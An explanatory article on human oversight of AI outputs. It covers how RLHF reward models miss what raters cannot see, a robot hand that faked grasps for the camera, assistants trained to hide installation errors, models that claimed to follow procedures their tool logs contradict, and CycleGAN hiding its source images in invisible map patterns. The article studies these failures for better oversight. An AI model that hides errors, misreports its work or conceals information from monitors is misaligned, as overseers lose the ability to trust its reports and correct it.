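# Overseeing AI outputs that human reviewers cannot perceive or read

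## What human reviewers see when a model is trained

Human oversight of AI means having people judge what an AI system produces. Developers use these judgments to train the system and to decide whether it is fit to release. The person judging, called the reviewer or rater, may be a contractor comparing two chatbot answers or a mathematician reading a machine-written proof. Reviewers base their judgments on what they can see, hear or read in the time available. Outputs also carry information in other ways, such as in the exact values of an image's pixels or the statistics of a long list of numbers. Any route by which an output carries information is called a channel, and oversight becomes difficult when a channel carries important information that the reviewer cannot perceive or read.

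### How a judgment becomes a training signal

The best-known way to train a system on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write that reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, so Christiano and colleagues used people's judgments instead of a hand-written reward.

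The system produces two outputs, and a person chooses the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each output a score that predicts what people would pick. The system then learns to produce outputs that score highly. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

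Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model built by OpenAI. The model first trained on sample answers written by a team of 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model trained on those rankings. The last stage used some 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. According to the paper, the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

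RLHF is now one of several stages in training a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can verify the result. Lambert writes that human feedback is used to shape style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and he warns that the reward in RLHF is "at best a proxy objective".

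### What the score can and cannot contain

The usual reward model rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

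Fitting the reward model means using the formula in reverse to infer scores from recorded choices. If raters choose A over B in a fraction p of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). If A and B differ only in something the rater cannot detect, the rater has no basis for choosing, so p is one half and the gap is ln(1), or zero. More data will not help, because it only brings the estimate of p closer to one half. The 2017 interface also let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each and pulled their scores together in the same way. If a rater said the clips could not be compared, the pair was excluded from the data.

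So the choice of who supplies the labels determines in advance "which distinctions the reward model can learn" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026, a theoretical treatment of deep learning). Training neither encourages nor discourages a feature with a zero gap, but that does not make the feature random. Developers normally penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, as a standard part of the method (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026), so a habit the starting model had will probably survive if no rater can detect it.

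A hidden feature is worse when it improves something reviewers can see. Suppose a chatbot's answer reads more convincingly with an invented reference than with an admission that there is none, and raters have no time to look references up. If they pick the answer with the invented reference 73 times in 100, the reward model scores it one point higher and training pushes the chatbot towards inventing references. The raters only meant to choose the more convincing answer, but their choices affect the reward model in the same way as deliberate votes for fabrication.

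The two usual precautions against rater error don't address limits that all raters share. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This accounts for scattered mistakes but not for one that everyone makes in the same direction. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their model had just learned its contractors' quirks by asking people who had supplied no training data, and they preferred its answers at about the same rate. This is good evidence against individual quirks, but the second group has the same senses as the first, and usually the same few minutes to judge, so their agreement is little help in detecting a limit they share.

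### Imperceptible, illegible, unobserved

A reviewer can miss something for quite different reasons, and the reason decides what would help.

A feature of an output is imperceptible when it is present but human senses cannot detect it. A dog, for example, can hear a dog whistle that its owner barely hears. Attention and expertise do not help a reviewer perceive such a feature, though an instrument might detect it.

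A feature is illegible when the reviewer perceives it but cannot interpret it with the time and knowledge available. For example, someone who has ten minutes to sign forty pages of loan terms can see every word but cannot work out what the terms mean. Christiano and colleagues may have encountered a mild version of this problem with the Atari game Qbert. Their agent never learned to beat the first level from real human feedback, and they suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. The problem grows as AI systems become more capable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in AI systems that act on their own, notes that supervision becomes harder when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside that person's expertise.

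A feature is unobserved when it is part of what the system did but the reviewer isn't shown it. The standard robotics tasks in the 2017 study normally subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, but the researchers removed that penalty because torques are "not directly visible to a human supervisor". This was the right decision for a fair benchmark. It also means that a robot trained on video clips has no incentive to limit torque, except where the strain shows in its movement. The better-known example of an unobserved feature is a simulated robot hand that only seemed to be holding its object.

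Even a judge that makes no mistakes can't correct behavior it never sees. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, but they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The agent then began to play in ways the comparisons hadn't covered. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

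These categories describe a relation between an output and a reviewer, so a feature can move from one to another. Printing an image's pixel values turns a pattern too faint to see into a table too long to read. Similarly, a reviewer given the complete log of an agent's actions may have a record of what was previously unobserved but be unable to read it. Such a change is progress, but a reviewer who can't read the material still can't oversee it.

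### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 study, argued in 2016 that a reviewer's cleverness is not enough to prevent these problems. He imagined an overseer that is smarter than the agent it trains and asks it for a picture, with great weight on originality. The agent submits an altered copy of an existing picture. The agent had to look at only one picture to make the copy, but the overseer would have to consider every picture the agent might have copied to detect it. The overseer could therefore give a derivative picture full marks despite being better than the agent at art and reasoning.

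The computation that produced the picture contains evidence about how good the picture is, but the overseer lacks this evidence because the finished picture does not contain it. According to Christiano, this kind of supervision requires the overseer to be better informed than the agent about what is good. The overseer must know everything the agent knows that bears on the quality of an action. When this condition holds, an agent that pursues high marks can do no better than to act well. The informed oversight problem is how to put the overseer in that position.

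jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, an entry on the LessWrong wiki, states it more formally. An agent A produces an output y whose true value is U(y), and an overseer B pays it a reward B(y). For the incentives to come out right, B(y) must be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot predict where the overseer's estimate goes wrong. One of the entry's examples is an overseer who wants pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in them and who cannot tell which pictures have messages. Every picture must then get the same score for the same visible cat. At best the agent gains nothing by leaving messages out, and at worst the scoring ends up rewarding pictures that contain them.

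Another pair of examples uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the overseer wants a string of digits that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. The overseer cannot tell from the string alone whether it qualifies, but the agent could prove it by providing the input, which the overseer would check with a single calculation. Now suppose the overseer wants a string that did *not* come from any short input of that kind. An honest agent has no comparable proof to offer, and a dishonest one can withhold the input. Safety requirements are often like this second, harder case because they require something to be absent, such as a hidden message or a back door in the program.

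Others suggested to Christiano giving a low mark to anything the overseer cannot follow. He answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a developer who forbids them gives up much of what the system can do. He also doubted that the rule has a clear meaning, since every action has some consequences we understand and others we don't. The copied picture seems to me a harder case for the rule, because the overseer understands it perfectly well as a picture and has no idea that anything is missing.

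### Three kinds of remedy

Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI systems whose abilities exceed those of their reviewers. AI feedback already supplements human labels in many training pipelines, but more elaborate oversight protocols remain largely experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production as of October 2026.

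Some remedies keep the person as judge and supply better tools. A tool may be a simple display that amplifies a faint pattern, or a critic model, which is an AI model that comments on an output to help a person judge it. According to research reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, but they also report flaws that are not there. Another option is to ask the agent to explain its own work, but Christiano pointed out in 2016 that the agent is trained to get a high score, and the most useful explanation sometimes lowers that score.

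Other remedies replace the human reviewer of each output with an AI model or a program. An automated judge is an AI model that scores outputs, often by applying principles or rubrics that people wrote. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) traces this approach through several lines of work. The judge can read far more than a person can, but if it misses a difference between outputs, the reward gap is still zero. An automated check is a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker, that accepts or rejects an output by a fixed rule. Its result depends only on what the rule covers, so persuasive writing has no effect on it.

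The remaining approach is to examine the computation inside the model that produced the output. For the copied picture, this could be easy if the agent consulted a library of images through an attention mechanism, the component that selects which inputs to draw on. The overseer can then check which images it used. If the agent memorised the original during training, there is no such list to check, and the evidence lies somewhere in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The drawback, according to jessicat, is that the overseer must understand something about how the particular agent works, and a method that depends on one architecture may be of little use on another.

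## Raters who see only part of what the system did

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. A person compared short clips, all from one camera angle, and picked the better attempt. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so on screen it seemed to be holding the ball.

OpenAI's blog post announcing the method, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), gives the hand as an example of an agent that tricks its evaluators. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The post warns more generally that the method performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about "what behaviors look correct".

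A flat picture contains little information about depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look almost the same as a hand around it. The rater made the mistake because they lacked a fact needed to judge correctly, not because they were careless, which makes this a small case of the informed oversight problem.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article on systems that satisfy the literal objective but not its purpose, traces the failure to the human feedback that trained the reward model. It adds that more feedback can correct an agent that exploits a reward model's inaccuracies. That works when the reward model has had too little data, as with the Pong agent, for which human comparisons stopped early in training. But people did rate the robot hand, and more ratings from the same camera view would only have confirmed the mistake. The white lines changed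 what the rater could see, but someone had to notice the trick first, and neither account describes how they did.

### What the votes measure

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what a system learns from human feedback when the rater sees only part of what happened. They kept most of the assumptions of earlier theory but dropped the one that the rater sees everything. In one of their examples, a chatbot searches the web, and the user gives its answer a thumbs up or down without seeing the pages it read. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such ratings.

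In their model, an episode s is the full sequence of states that the system passes through. Each state has a reward that reflects how much the rater values it, and the *true return* G(s) is the total reward over the episode. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a camera clip or a log file, and several different episodes may produce the same observation. The rater therefore has to form a belief about what happened. Let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability that the rater gives to episode s′ on seeing O(s). The *inferred return* is the average true return under that belief:

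G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 points and a hover is worth 0, and a rater who sees the hand in front of the ball thinks there is an 80% chance of a real grasp. The inferred return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, whichever of the two happened. If it was a grasp, the rater has undervalued it by 2 points. If it was a hover, the rater has overvalued it by 8. Lang and colleagues call these amounts the underestimation error, E⁻, and the overestimation error, E⁺:

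E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Standard training maximizes the inferred return, G_obs, because it has only the rater's votes to learn from. Those votes still follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but with inferred returns as the scores. Training reverses the formula to turn vote shares into score gaps, so it recovers gaps in G_obs and treats them as gaps in G. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model converges on G_obs, give or take a constant. The system then learns whichever policy, or way of behaving, has the highest average G_obs.

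Lang and colleagues write J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for the average return the rater infers. A high J means that good episodes are likely, while a high J_obs means that the rater tends to believe they happened. They show that the problem also affects direct preference optimization, a common alternative that trains on votes without a separate reward model.

J and J_obs are always equal if the rater knows the policy and reasons perfectly about it, because the rater's errors then cancel out on average. For example, a rater who knew that the hand hovers nine times in ten would give an ambiguous clip a score of 1, which is the true average. Lang and colleagues regard such a rater as unrealistic, and their main model keeps the rater's beliefs fixed while training changes the policy. Real raters can become suspicious, so the model may overstate how long a trick keeps working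 once people start to catch it. Fixed beliefs are a fair assumption for a trick that nobody catches.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The paper defines two kinds of bad behavior by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the rater overestimates it more on average and its inferred return is higher. It shows *overjustification* if the rater underestimates it less on average and its true return is lower.

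Overjustification can do more harm than good, even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. A 15-minute account of last week's work would leave time to discuss what to do next. Instead, the student spends the whole hour on the account, so the adviser learns more about the past week but gives less useful direction.

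Their main theorem covers cases where standard training and the true objective favor different policies. If each state always produces the same observation, the policy that training favors must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang's blog post about the paper, also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), has a short proof. For any single episode, at least one of the two errors is zero, so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over episodes gives

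J_obs − J = (average E⁺) − (average E⁻)

The policy that training favors has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side can be larger only if the average overestimation is higher or the average underestimation is lower. Higher overestimation combined with higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation combined with lower J is overjustification.

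Lang notes that a system can meet this definition of "deceptive" without intending to cause a false belief. The robot hand is a likely example, since its training favored the movements people voted for, and they chose ones that looked like a grasp.

When an answer is simply right or wrong and the rater is always certain, the average overestimation error is the probability of a false positive, meaning a wrong answer that the rater accepts. Lang points to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), in which evaluators' false positive rate rose after the model was trained with RLHF. That result fits the theorem, but it is indirect evidence about raters who lack a full view, because the evaluators mostly lacked time to check the output.

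### The hidden error message

In the paper's main worked example, an AI assistant installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on the card. The rater reads a log of the messages that the installation commands produce. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5.

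The assistant can also add code to the CUDA command to discard any error message. The user would rather know about a failure, so a hidden failure carries an extra penalty of r points, with r = 1 in the paper's main experiments.

If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, there are two possible explanations. The assistant may have stopped after the drivers, for a true return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a true return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, they infer a return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A failure that appears in the log scores 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding it raises the score by two points even though it lowers the true return by one.

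If the installation succeeds half the time, the averages are as follows.

- With normal logging, the true return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the inferred return is the same.
- With errors hidden, the true return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, and the inferred return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

Training favors the assistant that hides errors, and the rater overestimates it by 1.5 points on average. This is deceptive inflation.

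A more suspicious rater would help, but the necessary level of suspicion is high. If p_H is the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing the silent log, a hidden failure scores 1 − p_H(5 + r). It beats a visible failure when that number is above −4, which means

p_H < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so a rater who suspects a cover-up 80% of the time still trains the assistant to cover up.

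A rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, and the rater's suspicion is 90%. The table compares this case with the earlier one.

| What the assistant does after the drivers | True return (50% success) | Inferred return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Inferred return (90% suspicion) |
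|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

Stopping is now the right choice, but it leaves the silent log that the rater distrusts. In what is called overjustification, training instead favors an installation that will probably fail, because the visible failure proves that the assistant hid nothing. The true return falls from 1 to −2.5, and the average underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0.

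No intermediate level of suspicion would fix this case. Stopping always produces the silent log, while an attempt with hidden errors produces it only when it fails and otherwise earns 11 points. The attempt therefore looks better than stopping whenever success is possible. Lang and colleagues show that standard training cannot find the best policy in this example when the chance of success is above zero and below one third.

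In the paper's other example, an assistant has installed the programming language Python and can go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a message appears only if the installation fails. The assistant can choose a more detailed log, which the user finds annoying. Counting from after Python is installed, a success earns 5 points, a failure loses 1, and the detailed log takes 1 point off a success. If the chance of success is 50%, the default installation is best, with a true return of 2.

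Training never favors the quiet attempt, however much the rater trusts a silent log, because a quiet success looks the same as doing nothing and a failure is visible. If the rater thinks a silent log means success 90% of the time, doing nothing scores 4.5 and the quiet attempt scores 1.75. If the rater thinks it means success only 10% of the time, the detailed log scores highest, at 1.5. The assistant learns either to take credit for work it never did or to produce documentation that the user did not want.

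Lang and colleagues tested these predictions with a simulated rater whose choices followed their formula. In the CUDA example, the assistant switched behavior at the points the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example, all but four of the tested settings matched the theory. This is a good check on the algebra, but it does not measure how often real raters create these incentives, since no people took part. They acknowledge that people do not choose according to the formula, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

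### When developers know what the rater believes

Part of the problem is that standard training treats raters as if they saw everything. Lang and colleagues consider what happens if developers instead model what the rater believes after seeing each log. The votes then reveal average values over the episodes the rater thinks could have produced each log, and developers have to work back from those averages to the value of each episode.

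This works in the NumPy example. Suppose the developers infer from the votes that a silent log scores 4.5, and they know that the rater's trust is 90%. They also need the value of doing nothing after Python. They can calculate it from the scores of other logs that have only one explanation, because those logs involve the same states and an episode's return is the sum of the rewards for its states. The value is 0 on the scale above. If x is the value of a quiet success, then 0.9x + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, so x = 5. This is correct, and the assistant learns to install NumPy quietly.

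In the CUDA example, the same method has a problem with successful installations, which leave the same message whether or not the command would have hidden an error. If the rater thinks both versions are equally likely, the votes show only that they are worth 10 points on average. Both could be worth 10, or the version with error-hiding could be worth 30 and the ordinary version −10. The rater would vote the same way in every possible comparison under either set of values, so no amount of feedback can show which set is right. If the learning program uses 30 and −10, it trains the assistant to hide errors even though its model of the rater is correct.

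Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. They treat the rater's beliefs as a matrix **B**, which turns a list of true returns into the averages that votes reveal. Another matrix, Γ, turns rewards for states into returns for episodes. The ambiguity is

ker **B** ∩ im Γ

The kernel of **B** contains every change to the returns that leaves all the averages unchanged. The image of Γ contains only returns that some set of state rewards could produce. A change that belongs to both sets is possible and undetectable. If zero is the only such change, feedback determines the return function up to a constant, and that constant does not affect the choice of policy.

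Lang and colleagues tried this corrected training in four settings where standard training had failed, two for the CUDA example and two for the NumPy example. It found the best policy in both NumPy settings and one CUDA setting. In the other CUDA setting, the assistant still hid errors. The theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in the CUDA settings, which would allow this failure. It therefore explains only the NumPy successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck.

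The method would be hard to use outside such small examples because developers would need to know each rater's beliefs, which differ from person to person, and nobody holds a belief about every detail of a complicated computer system. The paper suggests modeling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them. It also proves that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But Lang warns in his post that the ambiguity will usually remain, and the paper includes an example in which a return function that fits the feedback leads to worse behavior than ignoring the problem would.

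Another suggestion is to combine many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full views. The rater could also ask the system what happened, but this requires a way to find out what the system has represented, a problem that researchers have explored with a thought experiment about a guarded vault.

### When a second observer helps

An obvious response to a limited view is to add more observers. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) gives a simple condition for when this helps. Mahran describes each observer by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups that the observer cannot tell apart. For a rater with one camera, a real grasp and a hover positioned to look like one belong to the same group.

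Mahran assumes that an input affects an observer's output only through how the observer perceives it. So a verdict cannot differ between two inputs in the same group, and neither can a score from an automated judge or a warning from a monitoring program. This is why a hidden failure and a decision to stop always receive the same score in the CUDA example.

A group of observers can tell two inputs apart if at least one of its members can. A new observer therefore helps only by telling apart a pair that none of the others can. In Mahran's words, "Two monitors that draw the same distinctions are one monitor." Ten more people watching the robot hand through the same camera still could not tell whether it was grasping the ball or only hovering near it. A camera at the side would show any gap between the hand and the ball.

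The side camera can help without being better than the front one. It also has a blind direction, but each view may separate positions that look identical in the other. A group of observers can therefore outperform its best member, but whether it does depends on how the group combines its findings. If nine people watch from the front and one from the side, a majority vote could discard the only useful observation.

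Mahran notes that a rater can see a difference and still judge it incorrectly, for example by misunderstanding the task. His condition also treats every pair as either distinguishable or not, which fits a missing camera angle better than a difference that a tired rater notices only half the time.

The condition suggests a specific fix for the installation example, which is to show raters a record of the commands themselves. The record would show whether the assistant tried to install CUDA and whether it discarded errors. Raters could then tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop, and could tell apart the two kinds of success that caused the ambiguity. Adding more raters to read the original log would not make either distinction possible.

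### A test with transcripts and tool-call logs

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tests this idea with AI assistants that use software tools. Some instructions specify how to do a job as well as what to produce. For example, an auditor might tell an assistant to open each file individually. The assistant can agree, process all the files with a single command, and then write a report that reads as though it had followed the instruction. The report does not include the tool-call log, which records every action the assistant asked its tools to perform.

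Shin gave six language models, released in 2024 and 2025, a task with 50 files and a tool that could process them in one batch. He defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which the assistant claimed to follow the requested procedure, minus the share in which it did so according to the log. When the request was worded most plainly, the models followed the procedure in none of the 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions.

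The models could often do the work when corrected or given a more explicit order. A single follow-up correction fixed all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it. An explicit order not to read in batches raised compliance to at least 90% for four models, but to only 10% for Llama 3.3, and had no effect on GPT-4o. Compliance also varied by procedure. Across the six models, it averaged 97% for an instruction to record a reason for each decision, which a reader can see in the text, and 4% for an instruction to mask personal data before analyzing it.

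Shin attributes this pattern to training that rewards text and ignores actions. This is plausible because a rater who sees only the report cannot reward individual reading itself, and a rater who believes the report gives credit for the reading even if it did not happen, which would be deceptive inflation. But the experiments did not vary the models' training rewards, so they do not establish the cause. Shin also argues mathematically that text-only rewards make a compliance gap inevitable, but his argument shows only that such rewards cannot distinguish a compliant assistant from one that takes a shortcut and writes the same report. Something else, such as the lower effort of a batch command, must make the model favour the shortcut.

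The blinded experiment tested whether people could detect the shortcut from the text. Ten volunteers without special expertise classified 29 matched pairs of sessions as genuine, partial or false compliance. One volunteer had information about the tool calls, so the headline results use the other nine. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.130, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With all ten volunteers it was 0.074. The logs showed that 15 of the sessions were compliant, meaning the assistant had read at least 90% of the files individually. The majority of the nine text-only raters identified none of them.

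That zero is less striking than it sounds, because nine people guessing evenly among three labels would reach a correct majority on only about two of the 15 sessions. A panel that distrusted every assistant would also score zero, since the count includes only compliant sessions. The low agreement among the volunteers is better evidence that they found little in the text to base their judgments on. The study had only 29 items and no experts, so it can't show what a trained auditor could do, and Shin acknowledges that experts might do better.

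Shin also gave the same text to six language models acting as automated judges. They averaged between 40% and 53% correct, with a best result of 60%, though he calls these figures preliminary. He compares them with the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. This is a weak standard because 15 of the 29 items were compliant, so a judge that always answered "compliant" would have scored 52%. The automated judges therefore showed little sign of reading the transcripts better than people did. Under Mahran's condition, we would expect this result if the transcripts do not distinguish the two ways of working.

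A program that scored the tool-call logs agreed with human reference labels at least 95% of the time. It used only two labels, compliant or not, so this figure is not directly comparable with the judges' scores, which used three. In separate work that Shin also calls preliminary, a small model trained to read the logs classified 98.3% of 288 new sessions correctly. A simple program with the logs did far better than people or language models without them, though the logs had a large built-in advantage because Shin defines actual compliance by what they contain.

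Shin goes further and argues that neither humans nor machines could reliably detect the gap from text alone. He relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem by which no analysis of a message can extract information that the message does not contain. The theorem does not determine how much information a particular transcript contains, so Shin assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the assistant's behavior is independent of the text. But some transcripts may reveal the shortcut, for example through details that a batch summary would miss.

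Tool-call logs are also limited, because they can show that an assistant opened a file but not that it used the contents. Shin's benchmark therefore plants errors in the files and separately scores how many the assistant finds. Who controls the log also matters. In Shin's setup, the software that runs the tools writes the log, and the assistant cannot control what is recorded. The rater in the CUDA example also had a log, but the assistant could decide which errors appeared in it.

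## An image translator that hid its source in the picture

A tool-call log helps raters by showing them something missing from the report. With a picture, reviewers can have the complete output on screen and still be unable to see part of it. A well-documented example is CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another, such as horses to zebras or aerial photographs to street maps. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. Later that year, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the street maps it produced carried an invisible record of the photographs they came from. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary.

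### Why the map has to carry extra information

CycleGAN learns from a set of photographs and a separate set of maps, without labels that match each map to its photograph. Training adjusts two neural networks, called generators. F turns a photograph x into a map, and G turns a map y into a photograph. Chu and colleagues give two conditions the generators should meet.

- The maps that F produces look like real maps, and the photographs that G produces look like real photographs.
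- A round trip returns the original, so G(F(x)) = x for every photograph and F(G(y)) = y for every map.

A discriminator, which is a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, enforces the first condition for each type of image. On its own, this condition would allow F to draw a convincing map of the wrong place. The second condition is meant to prevent that, much as translating a sentence into French and back is a check on the translation. Training enforces it with the cycle-consistency loss, a penalty that shrinks as the round trip becomes more exact:

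L_cyc = average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two images, pixel by pixel. Zhu and colleagues weighted this penalty ten times as heavily as the discriminators' scores.

The difficulty is that a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Suppose two photographs, x₁ and x₂, show the same street, but a roof is dark in one and light in the other. If F draws exactly the same map m for both, G receives the same input twice and can return only one picture. Its total error is then at least the difference between the photographs:

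‖G(m) − x₁‖₁ + ‖G(m) − x₂‖₁ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖₁

If a roof pixel has a brightness of 60 in one photograph and 200 in the other, the two errors add up to at least 140, whatever G returns. The loss can go lower only if the two maps differ, but both must still look like ordinary maps. A difference of one or two brightness levels meets both requirements. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, so choosing between two neighboring brightness levels for each could store about 24 kilobytes, enough for a small compressed photograph.

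### Dots on a roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a photograph it had not seen. It converted the photograph into a map, then converted the map back into a nearly identical photograph. A pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly in the reconstruction, although that part of the map looked solid gray. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried and with other sets of images.

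They then applied adaptive histogram equalization, a standard tool that increases the contrast around each pixel. This revealed a fine pattern in parts of the generated map that had looked empty, which did not appear in a real map treated the same way. Someone looking at the enhanced map can see that a pattern is there but cannot read it, so they cannot tell that it describes a roof.

To find out whether G depended on the pattern, the researchers ran a perturbation test. They added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

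V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

V is small when the noise has little effect on G's output and large when it disturbs something G uses. Averaged over 50 photographs, V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. This noise badly damaged the reconstruction, though a person would see no change in the map. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to make files smaller, also destroyed the reconstruction.

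The researchers also varied how smooth the noise was. When neighboring pixels received similar amounts of noise, V quickly fell to its minimum. G therefore responds strongly to *high-frequency* changes, which alternate from one pixel to the next. It responds only weakly to gradual changes, which include most of what people recognize as the map. Most of the information about the photograph was in a signal too fine and too faint to see.

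Another experiment connected the signal to particular objects. The researchers pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of the changes to a map of a different area did not reliably produce a tree, so the same pattern does not always stand for a tree.

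### How the objective produced the signal

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to make a neural network give a chosen output. Chu and colleagues showed that G was very easy to manipulate with such changes. They chose a target photograph x\* and an unrelated map y, then adjusted the map step by step to minimize ‖G(y) − x\*‖, the difference between G's output and the target. The map looked the same afterward, but G turned it into the target photograph. This worked with virtually any starting map.

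Ordinary CycleGAN training minimizes ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, which has the same form. It trains F to produce a map that makes G output the photograph F started from, which is why the paper describes training as "continually mounting an adversarial attack on G".

An ordinary attack targets a fixed network, but CycleGAN's training also adjusts G to reduce the same loss, so G becomes easier to manipulate. Chu and colleagues found that the change needed to produce a chosen photograph became smaller as training went on.

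Nobody designed a code, and the result does not require a motive to conceal anything, although the paper says that the model learns to "hide" information and "cheat". The objective rewards realistic maps and exact round trips, but has no term for where the information should be stored. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, lists the case among systems that met their objective as written but not as intended. It notes that this can happen in any system that optimizes an objective, not only in reinforcement learning.

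Human raters would not have prevented the translator from hiding its source. Zhu and colleagues showed people a real map or photograph beside a generated one and asked which was real. This is a sensible test of realism, but a map with the faint signal looks the same as one without it, so the gap between their scores in the Bradley–Terry formula would be zero.

The discriminators' failure is more surprising, since they work directly from pixel values. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) suggest that the task may be too hard for a discriminator because it never sees a real and a generated version of the same scene.

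### Wrong translations that still reconstruct perfectly

The signal lets CycleGAN reconstruct the original image well even when the translation is bad. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn frames from a driving video game into maps that use a different color for each type of object. In one frame, it colored a car as part building and part tree, but translating the map back still produced the original car.

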